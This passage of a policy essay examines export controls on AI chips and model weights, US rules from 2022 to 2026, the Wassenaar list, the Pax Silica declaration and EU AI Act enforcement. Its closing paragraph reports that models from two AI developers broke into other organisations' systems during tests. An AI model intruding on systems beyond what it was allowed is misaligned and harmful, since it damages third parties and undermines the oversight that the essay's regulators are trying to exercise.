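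In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the control on the last item. Security researchers who find a flaw often write a short program that proves an attacker could use it, then send the program to the company whose product is at fault. Researchers and companies, including Google, objected that they might need a licence each time they sent such a program across a border. They might even need one to show it to a foreign colleague in the same office, because American law can treat that as an export. Attackers could go on using the flaw while a licence was pending.

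The department dropped its draft, and American negotiators asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members narrowed the software control and exempted technology shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The United States did not publish its own rule until 2021, eight years after the original decision.

The control also failed to keep spyware from abusive governments. Italy applied it from 2015 but gave Hacking Team, a spyware maker in Milan, a broad licence to sell to dozens of countries. Italy withdrew the licence in 2016, after leaked company documents revealed sales to governments with poor human-rights records. Under the list, Italy had to have a licensing system but could decide who got a licence.

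### What the software cases imply for model weights

PGP's history suggests that export controls can do little about an open-weight model once people have copied it. A licence requirement could still keep private weights from some buyers, at least until someone steals them or a competitor publishes a comparable model. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, whereas a competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics.

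As with intrusion software, a control on models that can find software flaws would restrict both attackers and the people who repair the flaws, even if it covered only private weights. The 2017 exemptions depend on why people share information. That works for a report about a single flaw, but a buyer who gets a model's weights for defence can later use them for attack. If a company hosts the model itself, it can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, so conditions on what they use it for are easier to enforce.

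In October 2026 China's government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft would ban exports of large models offered as services after training on what Chinese law calls "core data", and of high-performance AI agents used in highly sensitive settings. It would require a licence for some tools that find software flaws. These criteria concern a model's data and use, whereas American rules have been based mainly on the amount of computation. Exporters already have to register sales of the listed technologies, although the government has not settled exactly what counts.

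### A blocked list and the ways around it

Wassenaar's need for consensus became a serious obstacle after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" since then, according to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). The European Commission (2025) wrote more cautiously that Russia's behaviour had made agreement difficult and kept the number of changes in 2024 small. The members negotiate in private, so outsiders cannot check who blocked what.

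Members can still agree on less contentious items. At the December 2025 plenary, the annual meeting that approves changes, they revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed-surveying equipment and parachutes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed controls on some temperature sensors, underwater cameras and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no AI chips, models or other AI items. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome was public by 4 December.

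The list has covered powerful computers for years, but it measures their speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter in scientific work such as weapons simulation. AI chips mostly work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. An Nvidia H100 is roughly fifteen times faster at 16 bits than at 64, so the measure greatly understates what it can do for AI.

Governments that wanted stricter controls have put them into national law. In July 2023, after talks with the United States, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment. The Netherlands did the same that September for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, and a year later for two older models. Neither country's rule named China. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines already needed a licence, and the Dutch government had never allowed one to be shipped to China. Wassenaar leaves licensing decisions to each country, which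 was enough in that case because only one country made the machines.

Other technologies have more suppliers, so states had to act together. During 2023 and 2024, Spain, France, Britain, Canada and others introduced very similar controls on quantum computers with at least 34 qubits (the machines' basic units) and low error rates. The matching numbers puzzled physicists, and the British government declined to explain them. The governments most likely copied a proposal that had failed at Wassenaar.

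The EU needed a legal mechanism to do the same, because its dual-use list is supposed to follow commitments that member states accept under the international regimes or treaties. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, even though the regimes had not adopted them by consensus. The Commission could then add quantum computers and advanced chips as EU-only entries. It used the same method for the list that took effect on 20 November 2026.

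That list controls chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. It now also covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. The second test matches one in the American AI-chip rules, but the main American threshold, as of January 2025, was a TPP of 4,800. Parallel lists like these leave gaps even among governments with the same aim. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a relevant area of 900 square millimetres has a performance density of about 5.6, so it meets the American threshold but neither of the European ones.

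Norway was expected to copy the 2026 changes to the EU control list, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea added advanced chips and chip-making equipment to its own list in September 2026. Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) attributes these additions to decisions of the four supplier regimes, but the EU says its own chip controls fall outside what those regimes agreed by consensus. The EU's account is more detailed and matches the Wassenaar chair's statement, so South Korea probably drew on the same parallel commitments as the EU.

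### The American exception for equivalent controls

The United States joined this parallel system in September 2024. A new rule required a licence to export certain quantum computers, chip-making tools, metal 3D printers and technology for advanced transistors to any country in the world. The same rule created the licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, officially called License Exception Implemented Export Controls. A country qualifies in three steps:

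1. A country adds one or more of the items to its own export-control list.
2. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether the country's rule uses "equivalent technical parameters" and whether these "substantially align" with the American ones.
3. If so, the Bureau enters the country beside that item in a table on its website. Exporters can then ship the item to that country, and among the countries listed for it, without individual licences.

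Italy, Japan and Britain were among the first countries to benefit, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*. Countries qualify item by item. A country that controls quantum computers but not metal 3D printers can receive the computers under the exception but would still need a licence for the printers. An AI certifier could do the same, so a country with good rules for data centres but none for model testing might qualify to buy chips before it qualified to sell models.

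The stated test compares the wording of two control lists. It does not cover how many licensing officers a country employs or how often its customs service catches smugglers. In the Financial Action Task Force's terms, it measures technical compliance but not effectiveness. The test is therefore quick and hard to dispute, but Toshiba Machine's false declaration would not have affected Japan's result.

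The American rule's stated aim is to harmonise controls with "like-minded countries", so a rival country that copied the American parameters exactly could not count on being listed.

The exception's value depends on the country. Even without it, the Bureau presumes that it will approve sales of these items to one group of countries, which Arnold & Porter's *Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing* (2024) identifies as Wassenaar's members except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. For these countries, the exception mainly saves time and paperwork. Countries outside the group that are not American adversaries face case-by-case review, so they have more to gain. There is little evidence so far that the exception persuades governments to change their laws, because several of the first beneficiaries had adopted their controls before it existed.

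The exception also does not apply to the American control-list entry for data-centre AI chips. A country could match every control in the Bureau's table without improving its access to those chips, because that access depends on separate rules.

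## Country conditions on the export of AI chips

Since 2022, the United States has attached many conditions to the sale of AI chips, some of which apply to whole countries, but it has never made sales depend on how well a country regulates AI safety. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to the certification plan in form, because it offered governments more chips in return for commitments. Its replacement, the rule of November 2026, has a narrower aim but requires some of the checks that a certification scheme would need.

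### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The rules of October 2022 required a licence to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. They covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then made two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but almost the same computing power. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and began to rely on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), released the same day, tightened the controls on chip-making equipment. The bureau said the two 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own.

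The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to the rest of Country Group D:5 and to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau would normally approve sales to these other countries, but it could now see them in advance.

The licence requirement also depended on who owned the buyer. A company needed a licence, wherever it was located, if it or its ultimate parent (the firm at the top of its chain of ownership) was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy chips that a Singaporean firm could buy without one, and Singapore could not have changed this by passing a law on AI.

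### The AI Diffusion Rule: three groups of countries

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended mostly on the destination. The rule seems very close to conditional market access. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it was meant to give access to "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

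Eighteen allies and partners could receive chips without a cap: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The Bureau would normally refuse licences for Macau and the D:5 countries. Every other country, well over a hundred of them, had a national allowance of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allowance came to about 50,000 of them:

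790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Newer chips would have used up the allowance faster. An Nvidia B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the allowance would have covered fewer than 22,000 of them.

A government could double its country's allowance, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an arrangement with the United States. It would have to align its policies on export control, technology security and clean energy with American ones. A country could gain better access by changing its policies, as under the certification plan. But the United States would negotiate each arrangement and judge the result, and the rule set out no procedure for adding a country to the favoured group of eighteen.

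Small orders did not count towards the allowance. Each customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

### Approved data centres and private model weights

Companies could also avoid the national cap by getting their data centres approved. The rule offered two kinds of authorisation:

- A universal authorisation was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favoured places. They could build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those places and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
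- A national authorisation was for companies headquartered anywhere except Macau or a D:5 country. It let a company buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years for data centres in a particular country.

A single approved company could thus have bought more than six times as many chips as its whole country could get under the basic cap. To qualify, it had to satisfy the Bureau about its physical security, cyber security, staff, suppliers and reporting. The authorisation certified that the operator could keep the chips safe, and depended little on how the operator's government regulated AI models.

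The rule also added the first American export control on model weights. It covered the private weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It exempted open-weight models, and any private model less capable than the best open-weight one, since controlling a weaker model would achieve little.

The White House justified these measures partly by the danger that powerful AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or mount cyber attacks, dangers that safety regulation of frontier models is also meant to reduce. Licensing, however, depended on who would receive the weights and how they would store them. A developer could have sent an untested model to an allied company in an allied country without a licence. The Bureau would normally have refused a licence to send a model to a Brazilian company, even if the model had been thoroughly tested.

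### Why the Diffusion Rule never took hold

Supporters thought the rule would stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries, and would keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries. The AI developer Anthropic backed the rule but wanted to lower the limit on small orders, because a smuggler could place many of them through different shell companies. It also wanted more chips for governments that signed an agreement with the United States.

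Chip makers and cloud companies objected strongly. Nvidia said the rule would hold back innovation and growth around the world. Microsoft, which could have used the universal authorisation, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. The rule also split the European Union, although goods move freely between its members. Ten member states were among the 18, while the other 17, including Poland, were in the middle group with Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland.

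Most of this was an objection to the list of favoured countries, and a certifier would face the same difficulty. A government can accept a lower ranking more easily if it knows what it failed and how to pass, but Switzerland had no way to find out.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. One reason it gave was that the rule hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a company that sells risk data.

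Because the announcement did not repeal the regulation, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it, as the law firm Pillsbury observed. Exporters also asked whether the announcement had suspended the 2023 ownership condition, which the Diffusion Rule had moved to a different part of the regulations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Bureau did not tell them until 31 May 2026 that the condition was still in force, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains.

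### The American AI Exports Program and the Gulf agreements

After the Diffusion Rule was shelved, the Trump administration turned to promoting exports and making deals with individual countries. A July 2025 executive order required the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose a package of chips, cloud services, models and applications for a particular country. If officials select the package, the companies can get government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

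The order's purpose was to spread American AI and make other countries less dependent on rivals' technology. A package has to comply with export controls and include measures to keep its models and systems secure. The order does not require the buyer's country to regulate AI in any particular way.

The Gulf agreements show that a government can obtain security and investment commitments by bargaining. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a partnership that included a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones, protect American technology from diversion, and invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

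That November the Commerce Department approved sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. At about 54,000 TPP a chip, that is 1.89 billion TPP for each company, more than twice the basic cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for a whole country.

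These agreements are faster than certification and can be tailored to the buyer. The Emirates, for example, could make promises that addressed American worries about Chinese access. But another government cannot tell from the terms what it would have to do to get the same result, and few countries could afford to meet the condition of investing in American data centres.

### Sales to China under conditions

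Under the Diffusion Rule, China would have had almost no chance of a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made it possible for China to buy some fairly advanced chips. Officials consider applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under a set limit. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919, qualify.

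The version in the Federal Register sets several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- The sale must not break the rules on military and other prohibited uses.
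- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

The volume limit could be generous. If Nvidia shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to ship 100,000 to China. A country in the Diffusion Rule's middle group could have received the same number of chips of that TPP by signing an arrangement with the US government. President Trump had also announced that the government would take 25% of the proceeds.

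The only technical examination in the arrangement is the laboratory test, which is meant to confirm the chip's speed. A Chinese company that bought these chips would not have to test the models it trained on them.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The 2023 ownership condition stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips abroad, but it did not clearly stop them from renting them. According to an article in The National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the ten largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably smuggled to China, but renting seemed to be legal and was much easier.

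On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It took effect on publication three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the rule, anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to companies with an ultimate parent there. In H100s:

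12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The 758th chip therefore puts the total over the threshold. With Nvidia's newer B300, the 223rd chip does. The Diffusion Rule let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence, but its limit applied to chips sold, while the new rule's limit applies to the computing power that certain customers can use.

An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting work between sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share work as a single system, even if the link is only digital. In the invented case above, Norland's start-up avoided its licence threshold by using two data centres. A rule of this kind would have counted them together if they were linked.

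The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre operator bought chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese firm, it needs a licence for that change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. An operator that was already serving such firms when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue.

### Checking the customer's customers

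A chip seller can rarely see who is using a data centre. The rule deals with this by making the seller ask. Suppose a Taiwanese company wants to sell servers to a data centre in Norway:

1. The seller asks the data centre how it checks its own customers, and keeps the answer in case the Bureau wants it.
2. The checks have to cover ownership and control, direct or indirect, so that a Chinese firm cannot hide behind a local subsidiary.
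3. They also have to consider what the customers do for others. If a Norwegian customer is training a model for a Chinese company, the computing power it uses can count towards the 12 million.
4. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the seller knows the chips are for a prohibited use. It must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

The third step comes from the rule's preamble, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes. This step makes the seller's job very hard, because a data centre may know its customers but not their clients.

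The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to rank or suggest products and content. The supplier must report the arrangement to the Bureau, and the system must not generate new content. This exemption is the only part of the rule that depends on what kind of AI runs on the chips. The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, since chips installed there are not exported.

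The Bureau also announced a new interpretation of the 2023 ownership condition, which required a licence to send chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country. In the preamble, the Bureau asserts that these words always covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half the computing power. It advises companies that had understood the condition differently to report themselves.

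The old and new tests apply to different data centres. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese firm, only the old test applies, because the firm uses 60% of the computing power but its 9.5 million TPP is below the new threshold. If a data centre has 100,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to the same firm, only the new test applies, because the firm uses 15.8 million TPP but only 1% of the computing power.

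Trager and colleagues wanted data centres with more than about 1,000 chips to know who their customers were and to report frontier training. The United States now demands similar knowledge of customers from data centres of a similar scale in other countries. Under the certification plan, data centre operators would check whether a customer had a licence to train frontier models, whereas the November rule requires them to check where the customer's parent company is based. Officials could use the same channel to check for licences if some country issued them.

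### Five countries and a warning

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the United States sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sale to the Bureau every month. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore keep receiving chips under the exemption, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence.

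For each application, officials will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it works with the Bureau on enforcement, according to another summary in The National Law Review (2026). The United States is therefore judging the government's performance, and a government could improve its companies' access by making its controls more effective or cooperating more on enforcement. This test goes further than the licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, which compares the wording of control lists.

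The rule still falls well short of certification. Summaries of it describe no published score, regular assessment or procedure for leaving the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Malaysia has no equivalent of the action plan that set out what Côte d'Ivoire had to do to leave the Financial Action Task Force's grey list.

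According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the department also warned every country that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions or by adding organisations to the Entity List, the American list of foreign parties that need special licences. Import restrictions would be a change, because the chip controls have so far worked through exports.

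There are a few signs that pressure of this kind can move a government. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, after months of American complaints about diversion. In November 2026, the week before the new rule, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Neither measure kept Malaysia off the list. It is too early to know whether they will help its applications, and if they don't, other governments will have less reason to copy them.

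Holland & Knight adds a sixth country, the United Arab Emirates, where it says sales need a licence unless they involve only certain preapproved organisations. Other law firms mention five countries in their summaries. The firms may be classifying the Emirates differently, since sales there already needed licences under the 2023 rules and the new rule restores those requirements, as Morrison Foerster notes.

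The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights. It also removed the special authorisation for data centres, so only the older, general programme for approved buyers remains.

### Doubts about the new rule

Several law firms question whether the Bureau had the power to do all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to say that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it.

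The Bureau responds that it is regulating the chips and what happens to them after export, which it has done for decades. This argument works fairly well for new sales. It is weaker when a foreign company lawfully bought a chip years ago and has not moved it, and only the company's customer has changed. The rule treats that change as an "in-country transfer", and no court has ruled on whether it is one. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". A court challenge would be difficult, though, because the export-control statute shields the Bureau's decisions from most of the usual grounds for suing an agency.

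The rule's origin is also odd. The Bureau said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The timing also suggests political pressure, since the rule came days after a scandal over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer.

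American policy on who may have AI chips has changed direction several times in under two years, through a worldwide cap, a promise not to enforce it, private agreements, sales to China and now a list of suspect countries. These changes matter more to a foreign government than the legal argument, because a regulator built to satisfy one version of the policy would have been of little use under the next.

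### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also tried to bring suppliers and buyers together. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The group's original declaration referred to reliable supply chains and trustworthy systems. The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

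On 15 November 2026, the day before the remote access rule came out, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" throughout. According to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, this has been the US government's official name for AI since President Trump ordered the change. According to a footnote in the declaration, some participants take the term to mean artificial intelligence.

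The signatories agree that they want to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft, illicit transfer or misuse could threaten the participants' security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and communications networks. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor" and reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their own policies on access to sensitive technology.

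Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* points out that the declaration is not legally binding and provides no money. The declaration neither requires a particular export control nor promises chips to those who adopt one, and it does not specify what happens to a country that falls short. Five proposed working groups are to fill in the details on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" and supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience. The Emirati state news agency WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

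Signing has not yet brought much protection from American export rules. Singapore signed on 15 November and was on the list of five diversion risks the next day. The new rule also disadvantages Israeli chip designers. It restricts what a foreign factory can do with advanced chips unless the designer has a certain status, and Holland & Knight says that companies headquartered in Israel need individual approval for one form of that status rather than getting it automatically.

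Italian press reports said that the European Union, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would sign the San Francisco Declaration within days. The EU had earlier worried about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and its freedom to make its own rules. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published on 25 November in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted the United States and nine partners, and called them an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration does not impose a blockade, but China would probably describe a safety-based scheme with the same members in the same way.

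### Ownership, diversion, security or safety

These measures contain four kinds of conditions, each meant to prevent a different problem. Ownership conditions keep chips from companies based in particular countries, and diversion conditions keep chips from later reaching a prohibited user. Security conditions protect chips and model weights from theft or intrusion. Safety conditions would reduce the danger from the models themselves.

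| Measure | Ownership | Diversion | Physical and cyber security | Model safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rules, 2022–23 | Buyer's ultimate parent | Licences for more than 40 further countries | None | None |
| Diffusion Rule: national caps | None | Government's export controls | Government's technology-security policy | None |
| Diffusion Rule: data centres | Operator's headquarters | Limits on location, reporting | Site, network and staff security | None |
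| Diffusion Rule: model weights | Recipient's headquarters | Limits on destination | Secure storage | None |
| AI Exports Program, 2025 | None | Compliance with export controls | Security of models and systems | None |
| Gulf approvals, 2025 | None | Reporting, protection against diversion | Security requirements | None |
| Sales to China, 2026 | None | Customer checks, ban on military use | None | None |
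| Remote access control, 2026 | Owners of the data centre's customers | Checks on customers and changes of use | None | None |
| Five countries, 2026 | Exemption for American-owned buyers | Country's export controls and cooperation, monthly reports | None | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | None | General promise to cooperate | General promise to protect technology | None |

A few conditions fit none of the columns. The limit on sales to China protects American customers' supply, the Emirates' investment promise brings money to the United States, and the Diffusion Rule's clean-energy commitment concerned how countries would power their data centres.

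Some measures come close to regulating model safety but stop short of it. The weights control used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same figure as California's law on frontier developers, so it would have covered roughly the right models, but it set no requirements for their behaviour. The AI Exports Program asks companies to secure their models, which helps protect against hackers but does not stop a model from giving dangerous assistance to a paying customer.

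An assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 may have gone further. The companies signed it when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and they consulted the American and Emirati governments in drafting it. It promised "secure, trusted, and responsible" development of AI, which could include testing models for dangerous abilities. But the companies announced it without publishing its full terms, and it placed obligations only on them and not on the Emirates.

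The absence of safety conditions is unsurprising, since export officials have no accepted standard for judging a country's AI regulator. If it set such conditions, the United States would also be asking other governments for something it does not require at home.

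## Restricting imports of AI from uncertified countries

Export controls put pressure on countries that need chips, while import restrictions put pressure on those that want to sell AI abroad. A country or bloc with a large market can impose import restrictions even if it makes no chips. The EU is the obvious candidate because it has about 450 million consumers and a law that already applies to foreign AI developers.

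How well an import restriction could be enforced depends on how much it covers. It could ban models trained in uncertified countries, the outputs of those models when hosted abroad, or any product made with their help. The import rule that Trager and colleagues propose would ban all three.

### Refusing a model

Suppose a German software company wants to license a model from Norland, a fictional country that has lost its safety certificate, and run it on servers in Frankfurt. Customs officers would not see the weights arrive, so the authorities would have to regulate the sale instead, for example by forbidding companies to use or resell any model not on an official register.

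For each approved model, the register could list the developer, the country of training and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the file. If the German company's file produces the same hash, the company has the registered model. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, and companies routinely adjust models before using them, so an adjusted Norland model would look like a new one. The authorities would then need training records showing which model it came from, and a dishonest seller could forge those.

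A ban on importing AI models from uncertified countries could be fairly effective at keeping large companies from using them, because these companies buy from a few known developers and sign contracts that auditors can read. It would do much less to stop people from using open-weight models, which anyone can copy.

### Refusing a hosted service

Suppose a French insurer handles claims with an assistant it rents from an Irish company, which passes each question to a model running in an uncertified country. Only text reaches France, and the authorities cannot tell from the text which model wrote it. To find out, they would need regular access to the Irish company's contracts, invoices and server logs, because the company could switch models overnight.

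If the foreign developer sells directly to Europeans, the authorities can order it to stop, or order app stores and internet providers to block it. Italy has tried this under data-protection law. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. In January 2025 the regulator issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, whose app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, and American companies were already offering the model from their own servers. A service ban would therefore have to cover every company that hosts the model, as well as its developer.

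### Refusing a car part designed with an unlicensed model

A product ban is much harder to enforce. Suppose a factory in Thailand makes an aluminium suspension arm for cars assembled in Spain, and one of its engineers used an unlicensed Norland model to redesign the arm and make it 15% lighter. The arm contains no software and passes every European strength test, so a customs officer could not tell from inspecting it that the model was used.

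The officer would have to rely on paperwork, such as dated design files, logs from the design software, and declarations by every supplier that it used only certified AI. Trager and colleagues point to chain-of-custody schemes like the Forest Stewardship Council's, which tracks certified wood from the forest to the shop. An auditor can catch a sawmill that sells more certified wood than it bought, but there is no similar quantity to check for a model's advice, and the engineer may have asked for it on a personal phone.

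Even a high rate of compliance would leave few clean cars. If a car has 2,000 bought-in parts, and each has a 99.9% chance of complying independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is:

0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135

Only about one car in seven would qualify. An exemption for minor uses of AI would solve this, but customs officials would then have to decide which uses are minor, such as whether using AI to redesign a suspension arm counts.

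Governments sometimes ban goods because of how they were made. Since June 2022 the United States has presumed that any goods from Xinjiang, in western China, involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Laboratories can help enforce that rule because chemical traces in cotton indicate where it grew, but a design carries no such trace. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals, considered banning goods made with those chemicals but not containing them, and decided that this was not feasible.

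Refusing the suspension arm would also do little for safety, since the arm is no more dangerous than one designed by hand. The best reason to refuse it is to deprive Norland's developer of customers, but bans on models and services already remove most of them. A workable import rule would probably extend no further than products that contain a model or connect to one.

### What the EU can refuse already

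The EU's AI Act applies directly to foreign developers. According to the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, those rules cover any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to a separate Commission guide.

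Article 2 of the Act, in the copy kept by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so hosting a system abroad does not avoid the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page gives the example of a European company that sends data to a foreign contractor and receives the output of a high-risk AI system. The suspension arm would almost certainly fall outside the Act, because the Act covers manufacturers that supply an AI system with their product, and the arm comes without one.

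The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three steps:

1. The AI Office, which does this work within the Commission, can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary.
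3. It can ask the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to take the model off the market.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission can fine providers that refuse, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

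The EU can therefore close its market to a dangerous foreign model, but it judges the provider rather than the provider's home country. A Norland developer that met all its European duties could sell in the EU even if Norland's regulator was weak, and a developer from a well-regulated country would get no credit for its government's work. This approach gives foreign governments little incentive to improve their own rules, whereas certification is meant to create one.

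### How the Commission has used these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

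In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Models from the two American companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

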